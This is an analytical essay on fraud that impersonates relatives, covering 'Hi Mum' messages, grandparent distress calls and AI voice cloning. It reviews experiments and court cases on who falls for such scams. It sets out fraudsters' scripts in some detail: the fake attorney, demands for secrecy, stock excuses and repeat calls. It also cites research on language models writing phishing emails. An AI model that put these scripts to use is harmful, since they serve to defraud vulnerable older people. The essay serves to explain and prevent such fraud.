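Personal detail makes a deceptive message more convincing, at least at work. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs and had a language model write phishing emails, which try to get the reader to open a harmful link. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth a colleague's name and a shared project. With each added level, participants rated the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they would choose to open the link rose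 by 28%. Over three steps the odds roughly double, so if 20% of people would open the link in the least detailed email, about 34% would open it in the most detailed one.

Participants knew the emails were simulated, so these are stated intentions, which may differ from what people do with a real inbox. Their explanations are more useful for thinking about families. Details that matched their working lives made an email credible, but wrong or vague details made it more suspicious. Participants had supplied the facts themselves, yet some emails still struck them as wrong. A fraudster who works from a few details on social media would probably make more mistakes, and a mother knows more about her son than most employees know about a colleague's project.

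Evidence on older readers is less relevant to messages written in a relative's name. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%) clicked a link in an AI-written phishing email, but the trial did not test impersonation of relatives. The email printed in the paper offered free coffee at an invented charity event.

None of this measures whether a mother would notice that a message isn't in her son's style. Familiarity probably helps her, as it seems to with voices, and one wrong word can be enough, such as "Mother" from a son who has never called her that. But people write differently when they are hurried or upset, and an impostor using the broken-phone story can blame odd spelling on a borrowed keyboard. Most people also don't study the style of a message from an account they know. A reasonable guess is that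 style exposes careless impostors but gives little protection against a fraudster with a good sample of the real person's messages.

### Text compared with voice

A text gives the recipient time to check it. A mother who reads that her daughter has broken her phone can show the message to her husband and ring the daughter's old number, whereas a distress call keeps her talking to people who are pressing her to act. If a fraudster has taken over a friend's account, a reply in the chat goes to the fraudster, and a call through the same app may too. An ordinary phone call to the friend's number is safer.

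Fraudsters can also take their time with written messages. Senders of British "Hi Mum" messages may write repeatedly before giving up on someone who doesn't answer, and a conversation can continue for days without anyone having to imitate a voice. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models could keep up believable exchanges for days or weeks, though they did not test this. Because a message costs almost nothing to send, the fraud can be profitable even if nearly everyone ignores it.

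Low cost also affects which people the fraudster pursues. A parent who replies "Which daughter?" takes more work to deceive than one who replies "Oh no, are you all right?", and a human fraudster may do better to move on to the next parent. A program that can hold thousands of conversations has much less reason to give up on doubtful parents. Automation could therefore bring in victims who are more sceptical than current victims, even if the messages are no more convincing.

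Fraudsters can also combine text with a cloned voice. Santander's head of fraud risk, Chris Ainsley, told The Independent that the bank was hearing of cases in which fraudsters used AI to imitate voices in WhatsApp voice notes. A prerecorded clip can't answer questions, but that matters much less in a chat, where people expect voice notes to be recordings. The fraudster can send a few seconds of a daughter's cloned voice and answer her mother's questions in text.

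"Hi Mum" messages are most likely to deceive parents in their fifties and sixties who chat with their grown children on WhatsApp, are used to helping them with money and can pay from a phone. A distress call can reach an 85-year-old who has never sent a text, and it gives even a cautious parent less time to think. Account takeover has the widest reach of the three because the victim doesn't need children or grandchildren. It can also deceive careful people who never answer unknown numbers, since the message comes from the account of someone they know.

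## Why people act on the request

Someone who believes a sobbing caller is their granddaughter has not yet agreed to pay. The caller still has to persuade them, and organised fraudsters script much of that conversation.

### The script and what it does to judgement

By July 2026 four men had pleaded guilty over call centres in the Dominican Republic that took more than $5 million from over 400 Americans, whose average age was 84. According to *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, an "opener" played a grandchild who had been in an accident, and a "closer" then rang as the grandchild's attorney and asked for money. The office's earlier release, *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, alleges that managers gave callers scripts and that staff kept a running scoreboard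 of which openers and closers had brought in money.

Prosecutors in Vermont have charged members of a similar operation in Montreal. The indictment alleges that the operation called people in more than 40 states between 2021 and 2024, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). Prosecutors estimate that it took $21 million, according to NBC Boston. The IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* describes the script as "crafted over time". Callers who track their results can drop a story that fails, so a script that has lasted for years probably works as a whole. Some of its lines may still be useless, because a useless line can survive alongside an effective one.

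The script usually starts by frightening the victim. The Maine Wire (2025) describes a version that prosecutors released, in which the grandchild was away at a funeral, crashed into a car that had run a red light, and is now under arrest for drunk driving. The funeral explains why he isn't at home. Because the other driver ran the light, he seems only partly to blame and his grandmother can feel sorry for him. The drinking makes it believable that he is in jail and ashamed.

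Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* that the emotion comes before the request because a change of mood early in a call can alter the listener's answer later. They had callers try to get personal information from 186 people recruited at a university, using scripts that combined a false identity, a step meant to change the listener's mood, and the request. The calls deceived a large fraction of participants, all of whom had agreed to receive a scam call within three months.

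Harris and colleagues also point to the time pressure of a live call, which can make people overlook their best option. A grandmother may feel that she must either pay or abandon her grandson, when she could also hang up and ring him. Suppose she would give $50,000 to keep him out of prison, and the caller wants $10,000. If she had to choose on the spot, paying would make sense as long as she saw more than a 20% chance that the call was genuine, so she could pay even while thinking it was probably a fraud. If she can check first, she loses nothing to a fraudster and can still help a real grandson ten minutes later. The caller therefore needs to stop her from checking more than to convince her completely.

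A second speaker, the "attorney", helps persuade a grandmother to act on the request. She has never heard him before, so she can't notice that he sounds wrong, and she expects a lawyer to know more than she does about bail. He also seems to confirm the story independently, although he and the "grandchild" work for the same people. In the script that The Maine Wire describes, the "grandchild" gives the grandparent a number for a public defender. Calling it probably feels like checking the story, but the person who answers is part of the fraud.

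The supposed relative sometimes speaks second. In July 2026 a supposed doctor rang an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, on Germany's Baltic coast, and told her that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and needed €30,000 in bail. A second caller then came on the line, posing as the woman's daughter. According to the police statement that Notebookcheck quotes, the voice sounded so much like the real daughter's that the woman initially believed the story. She had already heard about the accident from someone who sounded official, so she had a reason to expect her daughter to be upset.

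One grandmother set off to get the money, but on the way she happened to meet her real grandson and told him about it, and he called the police. Fraudsters demand secrecy to prevent such conversations. Callers in the Montreal case allegedly used the "gag order" excuse, Michigan Public (2025) reports. In the Dominican case, callers had a script for asking the grandparent to keep quiet so as not to embarrass the grandchild. Secrecy keeps the victim away from people who would doubt the story, though it does little to make the story more believable. It matters most after the call ends. The Montreal group's "bail bondsman" came for the money later the same day, so the victim had several hours in which a single phone call could have exposed the fraud.

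The script also includes an explanation for anything odd. The police have supposedly taken the grandson's phone, which would explain an unfamiliar number, and crying would explain a strange voice, so neither helps to distinguish him from an impostor. So many excuses should arouse suspicion, because a genuine call would rarely need them all. But a frightened person hears them one at a time, often in reply to a doubt they have just raised, and each sounds reasonable by itself.

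The Dominican callers often rang victims again, sometimes two or three more times, with a new reason to pay. They might claim a "mix up", or say that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash, which is almost exactly what callers told Sharon Brightwell in Florida. Someone who has already paid has an extra reason to believe the second request, because doubting it means admitting that the first payment went to a thief. The callers usually had the cash collected by rideshare drivers, who knew nothing about the fraud and so had no reason to seem nervous at the door.

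### What 4,100 Americans said they would do

The court cases show that the whole script can work, but not how often, because they leave out the people who hung up. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people would do what a caller asks. The researchers recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 versions of a call. Participants heard a single recording or read its transcript, then rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would comply.

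The experiment used five fraud scenarios. Two were about a MasterCard account and a Gmail account, a third asked for a donation, and the researchers label the fourth "police-grandma". The fifth used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs to impersonate a sister in distress. It had the highest compliance rate of any version, at 36.1%, compared with 16.5% overall.

Both figures combine people who said "yes" with people who were "unsure". The abstract's wording, "would or might comply", is accurate, but a reader could easily take 36.1% as the share who would pay. The share who said yes must be lower, possibly much lower. If two-thirds of the 36.1% were unsure, for example, only 12% said yes. During a real call, an unsure person might pay if the caller kept up the pressure, but might equally ring the sister. The combined figure is best read as the share of people who did not say no.

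The differences between scenarios are more informative than the totals. Compared with the MasterCard call, the odds of a "yes" or "unsure" answer were about 3 times as high for the donation request, 3.1 times for police-grandma and 5.33 times for the sister. The Gmail call did not differ significantly from the MasterCard one. These odds ratios make the differences in compliance look larger than they are. The sister call's compliance rate of 36.1% implies a rate of roughly 10% for the MasterCard call, so the sister call's rate was between three and four times as high.

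This result can't be attributed to the clone alone, because the sister call differed from the MasterCard call in its story and the relationship it claimed, as well as in its voice. Participants also didn't know the woman whose voice was cloned, so the call could not trigger the recognition that makes cloning dangerous. The 36.1% therefore measures how people respond to the idea of a sister in trouble, and can't show how they respond when they hear their own sister.

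Human voices also did well in the experiment. A donation request read by a person reached 32.6%, and the police-grandma call in a human voice reached 24.1%. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 110 people heard each version, so the cloned sister's 36.1% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The experiment therefore can't show that the cloned sister was more effective than a human stranger collecting for charity. The donation call relied on sympathy, so its result also suggests that people can comply without fearing for their own family.

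Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human, trustworthy or pleasant the caller seemed, whether they took the caller for a person or for AI. The researchers infer that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfect voice. That may well be true, but the finding is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Asking whether a caller was persuasive is nearly the same as asking whether you would do what the caller asked, and the ratings don't show what made a caller persuasive. All four ratings also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to attribute compliance to any one of them.

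Listeners rated AI callers lower on all four scales when the call was a scam than when it was neutral, and ratings of transcripts fell too. How human a caller seems therefore depends partly on what the caller wants. This may also help a fraudster, if a story that the listener accepts makes the voice seem more natural.

The experiment's figures for detecting AI look inconsistent. Participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI, but the rates were only 54.4% for people who never use AI and 51.2% for those who use it often. The lower figures probably combine the AI voices with other material, such as transcripts, where accuracy was 53.0%. The 70.3% mostly reflects participants' general suspicion, since they also mistook between 54% and 76% of the human callers for AI.

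These answers can't be used to forecast how many people would pay. Participants risked no money by saying yes in a survey, so the figures could be too high. But they were also calm, had no lawyer pressing them and did not believe that anyone they loved was in danger, so the figures could instead be too low. Heiding and colleagues think the main danger at present is that automated calls are cheap, not that they are unusually persuasive.

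### A trusted voice and a trusted number

In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned volunteers' voices and used the clones in scam calls to the volunteers' relatives or friends, with a trusted number on the display. Fourteen people took part, in seven pairs. From themes in the participants' accounts, the researchers concluded that a familiar voice from a trusted number was highly persuasive in getting people to follow through with the request. Participants thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, and they saw no immediate defence apart from code words.

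Only half of the participants received a call. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 59%, using a 95% confidence interval. The experiment also had no control group, so nobody received the same call in a stranger's voice or from an unknown number. The recipients may have complied because of the voice, the number or the request, or because they saw no reason to refuse a friend. The experiment does show that such a call can succeed against people who know the real speaker well, which the larger survey could not show.

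In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) tested separately how the caller's number and other features of a call affected what people did. In March 2017 they called the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University, who did not know about the experiment. A recorded message claimed to come from either the IRS, the American tax authority, or an invented university office called "W-2 Administration", after the US form that reports wages. People who pressed 1 then heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which identity thieves can use. For safety, the system recorded only whether they pressed any digits. The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered something and did not afterwards say that the call had failed to convince them.

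The researchers tried each of ten versions of the call on 300 phones. For their main comparisons, the table shows the share of phones on which the call possibly tricked someone.

| Comparison | First | Second | Significant after correction for several tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS or employer | 0.5% | 6.5% | Yes |
| Washington or toll-free number | 0.7% | 4.0% | Yes |
| Male or female synthetic voice | 0.7% | 3.3% | No |
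| Caller's name absent or displayed | 7.0% | 10.3% | No |
| Synthetic or recorded human voice | 0.7% | 2.0% | No |
| Reward or fear | 3.2% | 3.8% | No |

The paper's abstract highlights spoofed caller ID as a factor with a significant effect, but the test of the displayed name doesn't support this. On the 300 phones that displayed "W-2 Administration", 31 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 on the 300 phones that didn't. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the result is also compatible with the name doubling the number of people deceived. The toll-free number did make a difference to the IRS call, so the display can matter, although such a number makes a caller look like an institution, not a relative.

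Spoofing a relative's number probably has a larger effect than the one the experiment tried to measure for an office's name, but no experiment described here isolates it. The university staff had never dealt with the office whose name they saw, while a mother has seen her daughter's name on her phone hundreds of times, and each time it really was her daughter. She is also more likely to answer.

People can also see what they expect to see on a caller ID display. Three participants said a university caller ID helped convince them, although none of the calls came from a university number. The message had already made them think of their employer.

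Impersonating the employer worked better than impersonating the IRS, and this difference was the largest effect in the experiment. It is also the closest to relative impersonation fraud, because in both cases the caller exploits a relationship the target already has. But the employer call may have done better partly because nobody had warned the staff about that story. Many people who rejected the IRS call said that the IRS doesn't make such calls or that they already knew about the scam.

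Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the percentages greatly understate how persuasive the message was to the people who heard it. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 148 then entered at least one digit. People who stay on the line for the second step of a scam are much more likely than average to complete it.

Fear did no better than reward, which seems to contradict the usual explanation of distress calls. But this experiment tested only fear of a tax lawsuit or of a problem with next Friday's pay. No university ethics board would allow researchers to make 300 people believe that their child was in prison, so the kind of fear that distress calls provoke remains largely untested.

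### What a clone adds to a good story

The Dominican callers took about $12,500 per victim. Prosecutors say the callers used English-speaking employees and written scripts, and they don't mention synthetic voices. A cloned voice could still increase the number of people who fall for the fraud.

Victims often say that the voice convinced them. *Experiencing Deceptive AI* interviewed people deceived by deepfakes and found that they had relied on familiar voices and the social context, and had not verified who was calling. But such testimony can't show how much difference a clone makes, because people deceived by human impostors say the same. The account of the woman in Kühlungsborn, like that of Brightwell's call, is as consistent with a skilled human accomplice as with a clone.

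A cloned voice should matter most for people who are close to the point of paying. In the earlier example, the grandmother pays if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the call is genuine. A better voice changes nothing if the story alone takes her to 40%, or if she knows that her grandson is asleep upstairs. The clone changes the outcome for people who would otherwise have refused because the voice sounded wrong. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but they are probably more common among parents who speak to their children every day than among people who supply the grandson's name themselves.

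The risk of deception may also be large among friends and more distant relatives. In interviews with victims, people more readily believed impersonations of someone they knew moderately well, and checked them less often. An aunt who hears from her nephew twice a year may know his voice well enough to recognise it but not well enough to notice small errors. She may also feel awkward about questioning him. Because only victims were interviewed, the interviews can't show how many others in her position would have hung up.

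Even a perfect imitation of a voice can fail, because people sometimes don't do what a real caller they know asks. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aburrous and colleagues, in which women phoned 50 fellow employees who knew them and tried to get their online banking usernames and passwords. Of the employees, 32% gave the details away and the rest did not. However, a daughter begging for bail gives a stronger reason to help than a colleague asking for a password.

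A cloned voice can also make a call less convincing. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said the sound of an AI caller made them suspicious, whereas the same conversation seemed less artificial as text. A fraudster with a poor clone might do better to have a human accomplice make the call, or to send a "Hi Mum" message.

Cloning most likely moderately increases the share of people who comply, mainly among those who know the voice well enough that they would have rejected a human impostor. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that clones cause most of the deception in distress calls. It is also too limited to estimate the size of the increase, partly because, as Bhatti and colleagues note, research on why people fall for scams and research on fake audio have largely developed separately.

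To measure the effect of a familiar voice, researchers would have to change the voice and keep everything else the same. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues did this outside the context of fraud in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026). They asked 65 people to rate an online content creator they followed, and then an animated character that spoke the same words in a clone of the creator's voice and in an unfamiliar cloned voice. The familiar voice did not make the character's trustworthiness ratings significantly closer to the creator's. But the participants knew that the character wasn't the creator, whereas a victim of fraud believes she is talking to her daughter. Some also complained about the character's stiff face, which wouldn't be a problem on a phone call.

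A fraud experiment could use the same design with pairs of relatives. Each person would agree to receive a test call within the next few months, as in the experiment by Harris and colleagues. Half would hear a clone of their own relative's voice, and half would hear the same words in the cloned voice of a stranger of the same age, sex and accent. Within each group, some calls would show the relative's number and others an unknown one, to separate the effect of the voice from that of caller ID. To limit distress, the "relative" could ask for a small loan instead of reporting an arrest, though the experiment would then not test the effect of fear. The researchers would record who agreed to pay and who checked first. If 20% agreed when they heard the stranger's voice and 30% when they heard the clone, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting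 the difference, whereas the paired-call study had seven recipients in total.

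## Age, memory and personality

Many people assume that older people are the easiest to deceive, and American loss figures seem to support this. Of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025, those aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). People in their thirties and forties lost $4.6 billion.

A group's reported losses depend on how often fraudsters contact its members, how many of them believe the story, how much each believer can pay and how many victims report the crime. If fraudsters call the average grandparent twice as often as other people and take three times as much from each one they deceive, grandparents will lose six times as much per person, even if they are no more likely to believe a call.

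### Age in the American figures

Older people lose much more each time they are defrauded. Retirement Scam Guide's *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*, a website's summary of FBI data, gives an average loss of $38,500 for people aged 60 and over, compared with $20,699 for all ages. These averages imply that older people made about 200,000 of roughly a million complaints, or a fifth. About a quarter of Americans are that old, so older people seem slightly less likely to complain than the average American, though some complaints may give no age. Their losses vary widely, and about 12,400 of them, some 6% of those who complained, each lost more than $100,000. Even very credulous 25-year-olds could rarely lose that much, because few have that much money.

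The FTC's figures are harder to interpret. People aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion to fraud in 2025, and younger people reported losing $2.3 billion. These losses make up only $6.6 billion of the $15.9 billion the agency recorded, presumably because many people don't give their age when they report a fraud. The other $9.3 billion could easily change the ratio.

Older people accounted for $352 million, or 39%, of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI. Their share of all internet-crime losses was almost the same, at 37%, so there is no obvious sign that AI has shifted fraud towards the old. But distress scams made up only about $5 million of the AI total, and older people's share of those losses could be quite different.

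Neither agency knows how many people of each age the fraudsters contacted, so the share who believed them can't be calculated from these losses. The victims of the Dominican call centres were 84 on average, which probably reflects whom the callers chose to ring at least as much as who believed them.

### Young and old victims in Japan

In Japan, the age of the victims depends heavily on the story the scammer tells. Police there use the term "special fraud" for schemes in which a stranger wins the victim's trust by telephone or message. Older people were the victims in 83.7% of cases in 2019, according to *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, and in 88.2% in 2021, according to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022). By 2025 their share had dropped to just over half, although the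 number of cases with a victim aged 65 or over had risen from 12,724 in 2021 to 14,273 in 2025. The share fell because many younger people had begun to fall for a different story.

In that story, a caller posing as a police officer says the victim is under investigation, perhaps for money laundering, and must transfer all their money for inspection to avoid arrest. People in their twenties and thirties were the victims in nearly 40% of these cases over seven months of 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025). In the national police figures for the whole year, people in their thirties were the largest group of victims, while people in their seventies lost the most money.

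Both patterns appear in Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe. Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* records that people aged 65 or over were 51.1% of all special-fraud victims in 2025, but 66.1% of fake-police victims were between 20 and 59. Fake police accounted for 732 of the 1,967 cases. Even if all the other fake-police victims were 65 or over, people that age must have made up at least 61% of victims of the other frauds.

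The share is probably even higher for relative impersonation fraud. Miyazaki Prefectural Police's *特殊詐欺、ＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺事件 認知状況* (2026) reports that almost all victims of traditional "it's me" calls, such as those from a supposed son, were elderly. It gives this as one reason why the police began counting fake-police fraud separately in April 2026.

This doesn't prove that a 75-year-old is more likely than a 35-year-old to believe such a call, because a 35-year-old can't have the grown child whom the fraudster is imitating. The same is true of "Hi Mum" messages.

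The same change in April 2026 also added investment and romance frauds on social media to the category of special fraud. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) lists 358 "it's me" cases and 709 fake-police cases among 3,138 special frauds in the first half of 2026. People in their sixties were the largest group of victims, at 19.9%, but that figure covers all special frauds, so it can't show who believed someone posing as their son.

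A survey by Tobila Systems, a Japanese company that sells call-blocking services, comes closer to measuring belief because it covered people who had received a suspicious call from a supposed police officer. About 40% of them, and about half of those in their twenties, had thought the officer was real, according to Forbes JAPAN's *若者こそ危ないニセ警察詐欺、20代の5割が本物と信じる手口* (2026). More than 90% knew about this kind of fraud. The survey relied on memory and would have missed anyone who still believed the officer was real, but it doesn't support the idea that young people recognize fake callers more easily.

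Research that compares age groups has not settled the question either. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people were more common than others among victims of online fraud. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) describes an experiment by Nolte and colleagues in which young, middle-aged and older adults were about equally willing to respond to COVID-19 scam offers, although the older participants saw more risk and less benefit in the offers. That caution may not protect them from a distress call, because people who judge an offer calmly can still panic about a grandchild.

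### A false agency rings 644 older Americans

In late 2021, Yu, Mottola and colleagues ran a mock scam on 644 people in the Chicago area whose memory and knowledge they had already tested (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). The participants had an average age of 85.6 and belonged to a long-running study of ageing. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and sent participants letters, and in some cases emails, about unusual activity on the file that governed their retirement and health benefits. A live agent also tried to ring each participant twice, and asked those who answered for personal information.

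Of the 644 participants, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the calls nor rang the agency. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no personal information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information.

Some of the 68.5% who did not speak to the agent may have been out or asleep rather than suspicious. Among the 203 people who did speak to the agent, 52% engaged without scepticism, which is a better estimate of susceptibility. Close to 5% of all participants, or about one in six of those who spoke to the agent, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers think a real agency's name would have deceived more people, but these participants had spent years answering questions for a research project and may have been unusually cooperative. The experiment had no younger group,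 so it can't show whether old people are easier to deceive than young ones. Within the sample, age made no difference, with the sceptics averaging 85.8 years and the unsceptical 86.2.

Only 19 people with dementia spoke to the agent, but 15 of them (79%) engaged without scepticism, compared with 91 of the other 184 (49%). Most people with dementia never came to the phone, which may have protected them. Those 91 still made up 86% of everyone who engaged without scepticism, so a family that worries only about a relative with dementia will overlook most of the people this call deceived.

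Knowledge helped too. The sceptics averaged 80.0% on a test of financial literacy and the unsceptical 72.8%. Both the sceptics and the people who never answered scored higher than the unsceptical on a questionnaire about scam awareness. Some of those who never answered may have ignored the call because they suspected a scam. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, the unsceptical still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in financial literacy and general cognition were no longer statistically significant.

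A fake agency is a fairly good model for the "lawyer" or "police officer" in a distress call, but a poor one for the sobbing relative. Memory may matter more when the caller poses as a relative. A grandfather whose memory is failing may not recall, for example, that his grandson is in Spain this week, and so may have nothing to check the story against.

### Asking people after the fraud

Most research on fraud victims studies people who have already lost money. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 people in Ontario aged 60 or over who had no diagnosed cognitive impairment and managed their own finances. Fifty-one of them had been victims of fraud since the age of 50. The victims rated their own language, memory and attention lower than the non-victims rated theirs. They also scored lower on conscientiousness,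 meaning carefulness and attention to detail, and on honesty-humility, a trait that covers fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or agreeableness.

In the paper's results, a drop of ten points in self-rated cognition, on a scale from 24 to 120, about doubles the odds of being a victim. The odds ratio is 0.93 per point, so ten points multiply the odds by 1/0.93¹⁰, or about 2, and the reported confidence interval allows anything from 1.2 to 3.6. The paper states that the same drop makes a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim, which doesn't follow from these results. Once the analysis included cognition, neither personality trait added anything significant.

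A bigger problem is that the survey measured memory after the fraud. Someone who has handed $10,000 to a thief may feel foolish afterwards and agree more readily that they forget things, even if their memory hasn't changed. People with poor memories may also have forgotten a fraud and been counted as non-victims, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. Some of the frauds could have happened decades before the survey, and a victim's memory at 80 may be a poor guide to their memory at 55.

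Shang and colleagues found that more than 60% of studies on susceptibility to fraud attributed it to cognitive decline, but that there was no consensus on how cognitive decline makes people susceptible. Counting studies gives a weak survey as much weight as a strong experiment. In one study they cite, by Boyle and colleagues, susceptibility had a correlation of −0.30 with overall cognition, so differences in cognition accounted for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility. Ross and colleagues, the main dissenters in the review, argue that experience protects people from fraud more than cognition does. They point out that younger people are better at remembering to carry out a task in the laboratory, but older people are better at it in everyday life. Older people who notice their memory slipping may also become more cautious.

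In Japan, Ueno and colleagues tried to get round the timing problem by asking fraud victims to answer a questionnaire both as they were now and as they remembered being before the fraud. They compared 56 victims of special fraud who had reported to police in Kyoto with 99 people who had never been victims. The victims remembered being more confident that nobody would scam them, and quicker to pick up the phone, than the non-victims were. But victims' memories of their earlier confidence are especially unreliable, because the shock of being deceived makes it seem that they never expected it.

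The victims' current answers are more convincing because hindsight can't explain them. Even after the fraud, victims were more confident than people who had never been deceived. Some may have been confident because they felt they had learned from the fraud and would not be deceived again.

### Which traits matter when a relative asks

The table puts these results on a common scale. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen deceived person has a more vulnerable score than a randomly chosen undeceived person, so 50% would mean that the trait doesn't help predict who is deceived. The percentages are rough estimates calculated from the averages and effect sizes in the studies, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. For conscientiousness, the table uses an effect size of about 0.36, because the paper prints 0.036 but its test result implies the higher figure. In the rows for Yu and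 colleagues, the "undeceived" are the people who spoke to the agent and were sceptical.

| Trait | Study | Chance | Measured | Likely to matter in relative impersonation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scam awareness | Yu and colleagues | 61% | Before | Yes, if the person knows of this fraud |
| Low financial literacy | Yu and colleagues | 62% | Before | Probably little |
| Low tested cognition | Yu and colleagues | 57% (could be chance) | Before | Yes, especially with dementia |
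| High trust | Yu and colleagues | 55% (could be chance) | Before | Probably little |
| Low self-rated cognition | Judges and colleagues | 68% | After | Yes, but the link may be overstated |
| Low honesty-humility | Judges and colleagues | 61% | After | Probably not |
| Low conscientiousness | Judges and colleagues | 60% | After | Perhaps, through checking |
| Confidence, as recalled | Ueno and colleagues | 73% | After | Perhaps |
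| Confidence, at present | Ueno and colleagues | 62% | After | Perhaps |
| Answering the phone at once, as recalled | Ueno and colleagues | 71% | After | Yes, through exposure |

None of the traits measured before the fraud exceeds 62%, while three of those measured afterwards reach 68% or more. This difference is consistent with being defrauded changing how people describe themselves, but it doesn't prove it, because the studies also differ in country, type of fraud and method.

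The last column is a judgement, because none of these studies looked at relative impersonation fraud separately. The Ontario survey combined 15 kinds of fraud, including lottery, inheritance and miracle-cure scams as well as the grandparent scam. Only two of the 56 Kyoto victims had fallen for an "it's me" call, and most of the rest had fallen for frauds involving supposed officials or bills. Combining frauds like this is risky, because *Who Is Next?*, another study from Japan, found that victims had different profiles even across false bills, loan offers and refunds.

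Greed is the clearest example of a trait that shouldn't carry over from investment fraud to faked distress calls. A false investment attracts people who want a large return, and a person low in honesty-humility may be readier to join a scheme that seems slightly improper. A grandmother who sends money in response to a distress call expects to end up with less, so a selfish grandmother is more likely to refuse.

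The effect of risk-taking is harder to predict, because either choice can look risky. A woman who avoids risky investments may think paying is safer than hanging up when she hears that her grandson will spend the night in a cell. Her caution with money could therefore make her more likely to pay. In Kyoto, victims and non-victims did not differ significantly in the gambles they preferred, and Yu and colleagues found no significant link with risk aversion. These results are consistent with the argument, since most of the frauds in the two studies also did not depend on the hope of a large profit. However, they do not test it on impersonation of relatives.

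How much someone trusts people in general should also matter little. A woman who distrusts strangers won't apply that suspicion to a caller she believes is her son, though it could still help her if a supposed lawyer then takes the phone.

Financial literacy seems equally remote from the situation, since understanding compound interest doesn't help someone judge whether a grandson has crashed a car. It would be more useful to know that courts don't send drivers to collect bail. Scam awareness is closer to this kind of knowledge, but in Japan most of the people who believed a false police officer already knew about the fraud. Knowing about a fraud evidently doesn't ensure that a person will recognise it during the call.

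Conscientiousness could make a person either harder or easier to deceive. A careful person is more likely to ring back before paying, but may also feel a stronger duty to help and follow the caller's instructions exactly.

### Overconfidence

The best evidence on how confident people are of resisting this fraud is a Japanese police survey that Ueno and colleagues cite. Among victims of "it's me" fraud, 95.2% said they had thought they would not be fooled, as did 85.1% of the people whom fraudsters had tried and failed to deceive in the same way.

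On its own, the 95.2% figure is weak evidence that overconfidence is dangerous, because most people think they won't be fooled, and many of them are right. When a relative says "I'd never fall for that," the family learns almost nothing about whether she would. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the odds of having felt confident were about three and a half times as high among the victims. But Ueno and colleagues note that the police survey doesn't establish a statistically significant difference, and the victims were again answering in hindsight.

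Overconfidence could still plausibly harm families. A mother who is sure she would know her son's voice sees no reason to prepare for a call that imitates it, and if such a call comes, she may take recognizing the voice as proof that it is him. However, none of these surveys measured people's confidence in recognizing a relative's voice. Someone who doubts her ability to spot scams in general could still be certain she would know her own child's voice.

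### The person and the moment

These traits are supposed to be fairly stable, but the same person might pay a scammer one day and hang up the next. Ueno and colleagues describe an experiment by Kircanski and colleagues in which strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, made both older and younger adults more receptive to fraudulent advertisements. Ueno's team suggest that the strength of the emotion matters more than its kind. If so, questionnaires completed calmly at home may not predict well what the same person does when a child seems to be crying on the phone.

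In the experiment by Nolte and colleagues, people who tend to act rashly when they feel very good were more willing to respond to the scam offers. Yang and colleagues conclude that poor impulse control is a more likely cause of vulnerability to scams than age. For a distress call, the corresponding trait would be a tendency to act rashly when upset, which may not show when the person is calm. People who had been defrauded before were also more willing to respond to the offers, so experience of fraud doesn't reliably make people careful.

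Tiredness and everyday stress probably matter too, but these studies did not test them. Illness, grief or a call at three in the morning could have a much larger effect than the light memory task in Gohsen and colleagues' listening experiment.

Recorded victims are also too rare for a personality test to pick them out in advance. In 2020 Japanese police recorded 11,556 special-fraud victims among 36.17 million people aged 65 or over, about one in 3,100. Many more must have gone unreported, but even if a trait tripled the recorded risk, only about one in 1,000 older people with that trait would be recorded as victims each year.

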